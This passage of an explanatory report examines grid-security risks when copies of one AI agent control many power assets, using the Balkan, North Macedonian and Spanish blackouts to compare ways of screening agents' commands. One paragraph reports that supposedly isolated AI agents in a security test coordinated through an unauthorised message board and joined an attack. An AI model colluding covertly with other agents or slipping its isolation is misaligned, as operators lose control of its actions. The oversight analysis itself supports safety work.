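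But the city is no longer N-1 secure, because its demand exceeds the 3,600 MW limit. If one line failed, the others would carry 1,300 MW each and disconnect. At night, the same 600 MW would raise demand only to 1,200 MW, and the city could lose any two lines safely.

Grids already have spare generation and automatic load shedding to deal with a sudden change, which is a reason for reassurance. These defences work best against a shortage of generation across a wide area. They protect less well against an overloaded line or a local voltage problem, because frequency may stay normal until the lines have tripped. Load shedding also doesn't help when demand drops, as it did in Virginia.

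### Copies of one agent

Human operators rarely all make the same mistake in the same minute. A company that uses AI agents, however, may run hundreds of copies of one model with the same instructions. If the copies receive the same wrong forecast, or an update changes how they interpret an alarm, they are likely to make the same change on many devices at once. The change may even be reasonable for each device, as it was when every data centre in Virginia protected its own computers.

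For example, suppose a company has 100 battery sites of 20 MW each, and a separate copy of an agent runs each one. On average, each agent wrongly disconnects its site on one day in 1,000. The average loss is 2 MW a day however the errors are distributed, but the pattern of losses varies enormously:

| How the agents' errors are related | What the company sees | Loss of all 2,000 MW at once |
|---|---|---|
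| Independent | About 36 errors a year, nearly always 20 MW at a time | Practically never |
| 5% of each agent's errors affect every site | About 35 single-site errors a year | About once in 55 years |
| All errors affect every site | Nothing for years at a time | About once in 2.7 years |

The fleet with fully shared errors is the most dangerous, but it would usually look the safest. It has about a 70 per cent chance of getting through its first year without a mistake, while the fleet with independent errors would make one roughly every ten days. A manager who lowered the agents' risk rating after a good year, as Rogers' algorithm did after five successful phases, would be giving the lower rating to the most dangerous fleet.

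Errors made by copies on separate computers are not independent, because the copies still share a model and often the same data. Agents may also influence one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined one attack on another company during a security test. The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, so an operator can't assume that copies will act separately just because they were designed to.

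CIP-002 partly accounts for combined risk by rating a shared control system on the total output of the generators it could stop. NERC's reviewers found that many companies had responded by dividing their networks so that a single problem could not stop several generators. The rating system encouraged this real improvement in safety.

If copies of one AI agent had access to all of the divided networks, a single error could again stop every generator, even though each control system would still have its low rating. An operator could prevent this by rating all copies of an agent as one system, based on everything they can change together. The 100 battery agents would then be rated like a 2,000 MW plant, and the company would have to justify giving them that much access.

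This works only within one company. NERC's reviewers defined a coordinated attack as one on many low-impact systems, regardless of who owns them. The same model could run equipment for dozens of owners, each of which would see only its own 20 or 100 MW. A reliability coordinator could calculate the total, but only if companies reported which models controlled which equipment.

Operators could also stagger the copies' actions. This would have helped in the city with 200,000 cars to charge, because a few hours' delay would move most of the extra demand past the peak. But if frequency is falling fast, hundreds of batteries should respond together, and staggering them could cause a blackout. Staggering is therefore better suited to routine changes than to emergency responses whose combined effect engineers have already studied.

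Testing a change on one site before copying it to the rest also does little to prevent this risk. A trial will catch a faulty command, but not one that works as intended and causes harm only when many sites carry it out. The first battery site would disconnect without trouble, and so would the tenth. Someone has to track the combined change across sites and stop it at a level fixed in advance, as a cap on total change does.

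## Can system models see a cascade before it happens?

Checking a single write or tracking the combined effect of many requires a model of the network. The main objection to relying on such models is that grid operators already use them and still have blackouts. Before three recent European blackouts, routine checks failed to detect the danger, understated it or used assumptions that proved wrong.

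After the Balkan blackout of June 2024, engineers entered the first two failures into the models they had used that day. The models correctly showed which line would overload next, but they gave poor results for voltage, which finally collapsed.

### Twelve minutes in the Balkans

Grid operators in the region check their networks each evening for the next day, and regional coordination centres run similar checks across several countries. According to ENTSO-E, the checks for 21 June 2024 found the grid N-1 secure. They correctly predicted that losing the first 400 kV line would cause no critical overload in Montenegro or Albania.

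Nobody had studied the loss of both 400 kV lines, because they are in different areas and their joint failure is considered too unlikely to require study under the rules. Each had failed once in the previous two months. At that rate, the chance of the second failing within 12 minutes of the first is about 1 in 7,000. The real risk was probably higher, since both lines were in the same heatwave and the first failure put more load on the second.

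The N-1 rule required operators to notice, once the first line had failed, that the grid could no longer survive the loss of the second. They had 12 minutes and 17 seconds to do so, and the rule did not require them to foresee both failures.

The software's limited coverage was a bigger problem than its speed. Croatia's control room software repeated its N-1 check every minute, and Montenegro's every five minutes or whenever the grid's layout changed. The software in Albania and in Bosnia and Herzegovina ran every 15 minutes. The Bosnian model stopped at the border between Montenegro and Albania, so it did not include the second line, which runs from Albania to Greece. Croatia's model also left it out. Montenegro's replaced it with a fixed supply of power at the edge of the model, so it could not test the line's failure. Albania's software tested only failures inside its own grid, and it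 lacked some data from Kosovo, where the next line to overload ended.

The regional centres later repeated the calculation with the right lines removed. The next line to trip, at 220 kV, carried 18 per cent of its limit with everything in service. Losing the first 400 kV line raised its load to 34 per cent, and losing both 400 kV lines raised it to 117 per cent. Losing only the second would have left it below 90 per cent. When the centres also removed the 220 kV line, the model showed an overload of about 114 per cent on the line that had actually tripped next.

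The models also contained out-of-date information because operators in the region updated them only every eight hours. One model for that midday showed a power station producing 170 MW when it had already broken down. It also showed one 400 kV line as in service when it was out, and another as out when it was in service. Correcting these errors hardly changed the predicted load on the first 220 kV line to trip, which stayed at about 117 per cent.

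The predicted flows were close to the measured ones:

| Load as a share of the line's limit | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| First 400 kV line, before it failed | 24–26% | 26–28% |
| Second 400 kV line, before the first failed | 58–61% | 53–56% |
| Second 400 kV line, after the first failed | 66–69% | 62–64% |

The model overestimated the second line's load by a few points but predicted the increase almost exactly. This is encouraging for checking an agent's write, because the check depends mainly on how much the write would change the flows.

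The voltage results were much worse. ENTSO-E calls them "highly inaccurate", with calculated voltages well above the real ones. The regional centres did not use voltage limits in their security checks, partly because they did not trust the results. Operators had no software to warn them of a voltage collapse in real time. They were used to high voltage and considered that day's levels better than usual.

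### When a calculation has no answer

Voltage is hard to model near a collapse because the equations can stop having a solution. Suppose a city receives all its power over lines from a distant source that holds a constant voltage. Ignore the lines' losses and the reactive power they produce, and assume that the city's equipment uses none. Let v be the voltage in the city as a fraction of the source's. Let p be the city's demand multiplied by the lines' combined reactance (the part of impedance that consumes reactive power) and divided by the square of the source's voltage. Then

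v² = (1 + √(1 − 4p²)) / 2

| p | Voltage in the city |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.6 | No solution |

If two identical lines supply the city and p is 0.3, the voltage is a comfortable 95 per cent. Losing one line doubles the reactance, which raises p to 0.6 and makes the number under the square root negative. The remaining line couldn't deliver that much power at any voltage, so the real network would collapse unless demand fell.

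Software for a large grid can't use such a simple formula, so it usually starts with a guess and improves it step by step until the numbers settle. If they never settle, the grid may be about to collapse, or the method may have failed to find a solution that exists. ENTSO-E found that grid operators handle these cases in very different ways, and that some real-time checks in the Balkans failed to settle after 12:20 on the day of the blackout.

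An operator who lets software approve an agent's writes has to decide in advance what the software should do when a calculation fails. The safe choice is to refer the write to a person. Software that only checks for broken limits could approve the write by default, because a failed calculation won't show any.

### A correct warning in North Macedonia

Before the May 2025 blackout in North Macedonia, the regional centres found no overloaded lines and considered the grid N-1 secure for power flows. But the same analysis predicted that voltage at every 400 kV point in the country's grid would exceed the operating limit, according to the ICS Investigation Expert Panel.

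The grid operator, MEPSO, had not delivered a model of its network for that Sunday, so the centres reused the one from Tuesday 13 May, five days earlier. Even so, its predicted voltages were close to those that substations recorded. A newer model, which engineers built after the blackout, matched the measurements less well because it covered only one country and left out the neighbouring ones, which the older model included.

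MEPSO already knew about the problem and had adjusted the transformers' protection because of it. It also had more than two and a half hours between the first transformer disconnections and the blackout, which was enough time for almost any calculation, but it lacked equipment to absorb the surplus reactive power.

The warning was also hard to use because voltage had been too high almost every day for about a month, and the grid had survived each time. A nightly alarm would have correctly reported the high voltage but not shown which night the transformers would disconnect. To predict that, the model would have needed the transformers' protection settings and a simulation of how each disconnection affected the other transformers.

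### What Spain's planners assumed

Each day, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, calculates which power plants must run to keep the grid within its technical limits. These calculations assume every plant will meet its legal obligations, according to *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica's account of the April 2025 blackout.

According to the trade publication Strategic Energy, the operator scheduled ten large units, three nuclear and seven gas-fired, to control voltage on 28 April. One became unavailable the day before, and the operator did not replace it. EPRI notes that the number of units scheduled for voltage control was the lowest of any day in 2025.

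According to ENTSO-E, some conventional plants then did not provide the voltage control that the rules required. The rules were also weak. They required a plant to keep its reactive power in line with the required value at least 75 per cent of the time, but did not specify how quickly it should respond to a change in voltage and set no penalty for missing the target.

A model that assumes full compliance can therefore be too optimistic even if every plant obeys the rules. If each of the nine remaining units met the 75 per cent minimum exactly, and their lapses were independent, all nine would be in line only 0.75⁹, or about 7.5 per cent, of the time. On average, between six and seven would be in line.

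Red Eléctrica and the big utilities disagree about who should have seen the danger, and both have money and reputation at stake. Red Eléctrica blames plants that disconnected wrongly or failed to control voltage. The president of the utilities' association, quoted in Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), blames Red Eléctrica for not correcting a weakness in voltage control that had already caused several alerts. ENTSO-E's findings support part of each account, since some plants fell short of the rules and Red Eléctrica still had reactors it had not connected.

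Better records would help to settle such disputes and improve the models. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigation's descriptions of serious gaps in the records. Owners of some plants that disconnected before the blackout had no recordings of the fault, so the investigators could not find out why those plants had tripped. Engineers can't model a plant realistically without knowing how it behaved. Some clocks were also too far out of step to establish the order of events, and the published sequence may leave out some disconnections.

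### Which failures a better model would fix

The missed warnings had several causes, and only some of them lie in the calculations:

| Failure | Example | Would a better model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the wrong quantity | Balkan security checks did not use voltage limits | Yes, once its voltage results are reliable |
| Old or missing data | Balkan models up to eight hours old, and a five-day-old model in North Macedonia | It would have changed little in these two cases |
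| Neighbouring grids out of view | Three Balkan control rooms could not test the loss of the line to Greece | Yes, if the companies share their data |
| Equipment that behaves differently from the model | Spanish plants that did not control voltage as required | Only if someone tests the equipment |
| Protection settings missing from the model | Balkan relays that tripped overloaded lines within seconds | Yes, if owners report their settings |
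| A warning that did not prevent the failure | High voltage in North Macedonia | No |

An ordinary contingency analysis shows how heavily a line would be loaded but not how long it would stay in service, which depends on its protection settings. An overload of 117 per cent gives operators time to respond if the relay waits 20 minutes. In the Balkans the relays acted within seconds, so at the same overload the cascade had already started. There was a similar gap in the 2006 disturbance in continental Europe, where staff at one end of a line said they did not know the relay setting at the other.

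Old data calls for some caution, because it was only by luck that it mattered little in these cases. The errors in the Balkan model happened to have little effect on the lines that failed. In 2006, the companies had studied the effect of opening the line at one time, but they opened it at another, when conditions were different.

ENTSO-E gave high priority to letting Balkan grid operators see more of their neighbours' networks, and asked the affected operators to study voltage stability at least once a year. It gave low priority to finding a simple indicator of an approaching voltage collapse. That order makes sense for planning new equipment, but the indicator would be more useful for checking agents' writes, because a yearly study can't show whether the grid is close to collapse at the time of a write.

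### Testing a cascade simulator

Contingency analysis usually stops after the first loss. A cascade simulator continues, and each step adds assumptions that can change the result completely. In the four-line city, suppose charging cars have raised demand to 3,900 MW and one line fails. Each remaining line carries 1,300 MW, or 108 per cent of its rating. A simulator that disconnects every line above 100 per cent predicts a total blackout. For the same flows, a simulator that doesn't disconnect lines until they reach 110 per cent, like the one Rezaei and colleagues used, predicts that nobody loses power.

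Researchers can test a simulator by comparing the sizes of its simulated blackouts with those on record, as Yang and colleagues did with outages in the American north-west. This tests whether the simulator gets the overall risk about right, but not whether it can identify which control commands are dangerous. Two simulators could each predict that 10 of 1,000 possible line openings would cause a blackout, and produce the same range of blackout sizes, yet agree on only two of the ten openings. A planner could use either to estimate the yearly risk, but an operator deciding whether to approve an opening on which they disagree would get contradictory predictions.

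The repeated Balkan calculation is a harder test because it compares a specific sequence of failures with what happened. The model got the third and fourth failures right, in the right order. But the engineers already knew the sequence and removed each failed line themselves, so they did not test whether software could have followed the cascade alone. They also could not reproduce the voltage drop that turned three overloaded lines into a regional blackout.

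Running more simulations doesn't solve this problem. A study in the journal *Joule*, described in SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026), examined billions of possible triggers for blackouts in Europe, in scenarios ranging from today's carbon emissions to zero. It found that the grid could become more vulnerable as emissions fall. Spending another 1.1 to 2.5 billion euros a year on stability and transmission, about 2 per cent of current power system spending, could reduce the risk.

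Simulation is well suited to comparing scenarios in this way, because an error that affects all of them equally may not change their ranking. Such an error matters more when the simulation is used to approve a write. If a simulator leaves out the protection on a certain kind of plant, all of its billions of runs will contain the same error.

### Why a map gives a different ranking

Purely topological models avoid electrical calculations. They treat the grid as a map of points and links, and rank each link by its position, for example by how many of the shortest routes between points pass through it. These rankings are attractive as a basis for labels because they need little data and stay the same all day. They can also be badly wrong, because current doesn't follow the shortest route.

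Suppose a power plant sends 1,000 MW to a city over two routes. A direct line has an impedance of 4 units. The other route passes through a substation and consists of two lines with 0.5 units each. A model that assigns power to the route with the fewest links puts all of it on the direct line and ranks that line first. But the direct line actually carries 200 MW and the longer route 800 MW, because the longer route's total impedance is a quarter of the direct line's.

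The effects of a failure differ just as much. If the direct line fails, the flow on the other route rises by a quarter, to 1,000 MW. If the other route fails, the flow on the direct line becomes five times as large.

Adding impedances to the map improves the ranking but doesn't make it permanent. Suppose the plant shuts down and a generator at the substation supplies the 1,000 MW instead:

| Line | Plant supplies the city | Substation generator supplies the city |
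|---|---|---|
| Plant to city, direct | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| Plant to substation | 800 MW | 100 MW |
| Substation to city | 800 MW | 900 MW |

The line from the plant to the substation drops from joint first to joint last, even though the map and the impedances are the same. This helps explain why ranking by number of connections failed so badly in the experiment by Mylonas, Foti and colleagues. Maps are more reliable for ruling lines out, as with the dead-end branches in the simulations by Yang and colleagues.

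### Models that learn from simulations

Engineers can also train a neural network on the results of many simulations to estimate the result of a new one without solving all the equations. If it is fast enough, an operator could use it to screen every write an agent proposes and run the full simulation only for doubtful cases.

A neural network trained on a simulator's results inherits the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator leaves out voltage, the network can't learn about voltage collapse from those results, however closely it matches them. The network's average error can also be misleading, because most training examples come from ordinary conditions, while dangerous writes mostly occur in unusual ones.

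The voltage formula above shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the training examples stop at p = 0.4, and the model continues the straight line between its results at 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.5 it predicts a voltage of 84 per cent, but the true figure is 71. At 0.6 it predicts 79 per cent, when the network would already have collapsed. A neural network can fit a curve much better than this inside its training range, but it can't learn from those examples where the solutions end.

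A model trained only on Balkan operators' records would have had no example of the voltage collapse that happened in June 2024. Engineers could add simulated collapses to the training data, but only with a simulator that handles voltage better than the regional models did. The operator should also use software that detects when the grid is outside the range of the training examples and switches to the full calculation.

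### Does a model only have to beat a label?

Supporters of consequence models can reply that this standard is too strict. Fixed labels also miss dangerous writes, so an imperfect model would still be an improvement if it missed fewer.

This is a fair standard, but the three blackouts don't show that the models in use would have met it. Suppose an agent had proposed one of these writes:

| Proposed write | Worst-case label | Checks in use at the time | Improved check |
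|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the Albania–Greece line at 12:15 on 21 June 2024 | Refers it to a person | Showed only overloads on lower-voltage lines | Shows a 220 kV line at 117% |
| Closing the line that North Macedonia's operators had opened, at 03:00 on 18 May 2025 | Refers it to a person | Found no overloads, but predicted voltages above the limit | Shows voltage rising further |
| Cutting output at one Spanish solar plant at 12:32 on 28 April 2025 | Probably allows it | Assumed that plants would control voltage as required | Shows the danger only if it includes how plants really behave |

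In the first case, the label would have worked better than the real-time checks. But the person reviewing the request would probably have consulted those same checks, so the referral might not have prevented the mistake. In the second, the label and the model would both have flagged a risk, but only the model would have shown the reason for it. In the third, both could have missed the danger.

Three cases are far too few to choose a method. A proper comparison would apply both methods to a large sample of past writes, each with a record of the grid's state at the time. Both methods would have to refer the same number of writes to a person, because a method can catch every dangerous write by referring everything.

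Suppose the sample contains 100,000 writes, 100 of them dangerous, and staff have time to review 5,000. If the 5,000 writes chosen using the criticality label include 60 of the dangerous ones, and the 5,000 chosen using the system model include 80, the model misses 20 dangerous writes, half as many as the label. If the sample contained only ten dangerous writes, catching eight rather than six could easily be luck.

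The size of the missed failures matters too. If each of the 40 failures that the label missed caused a loss of 50 MW, the total would be 2,000 MW. If each of the 20 that the model missed was a voltage collapse of 2,000 MW, the total would be 40,000 MW. The label would then be the safer method, even though it missed twice as many failures.

The researchers should also decide which writes were dangerous, using a more detailed simulation that includes voltage and relay settings and uses measurements corrected afterwards. Outcomes alone aren't enough, since most writes did no visible harm because no further failure followed. The simulation has to be separate from the model under test. Otherwise the model is compared with itself and gets a perfect score, as Rafy's did before he introduced errors. The researchers should then repeat the comparison with old data and with a neighbouring grid missing,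 and report the results separately for peak load, low load and the period after a first failure.

Grid operators in central Europe already have some of the necessary records. They produce a snapshot of the grid's actual state every 5 to 60 minutes, and their coordination centres compare these snapshots with the forecasts. The Balkan centres had no such process when ENTSO-E investigated the 2024 blackout, and their quality checks mostly measured whether the results had arrived on time.
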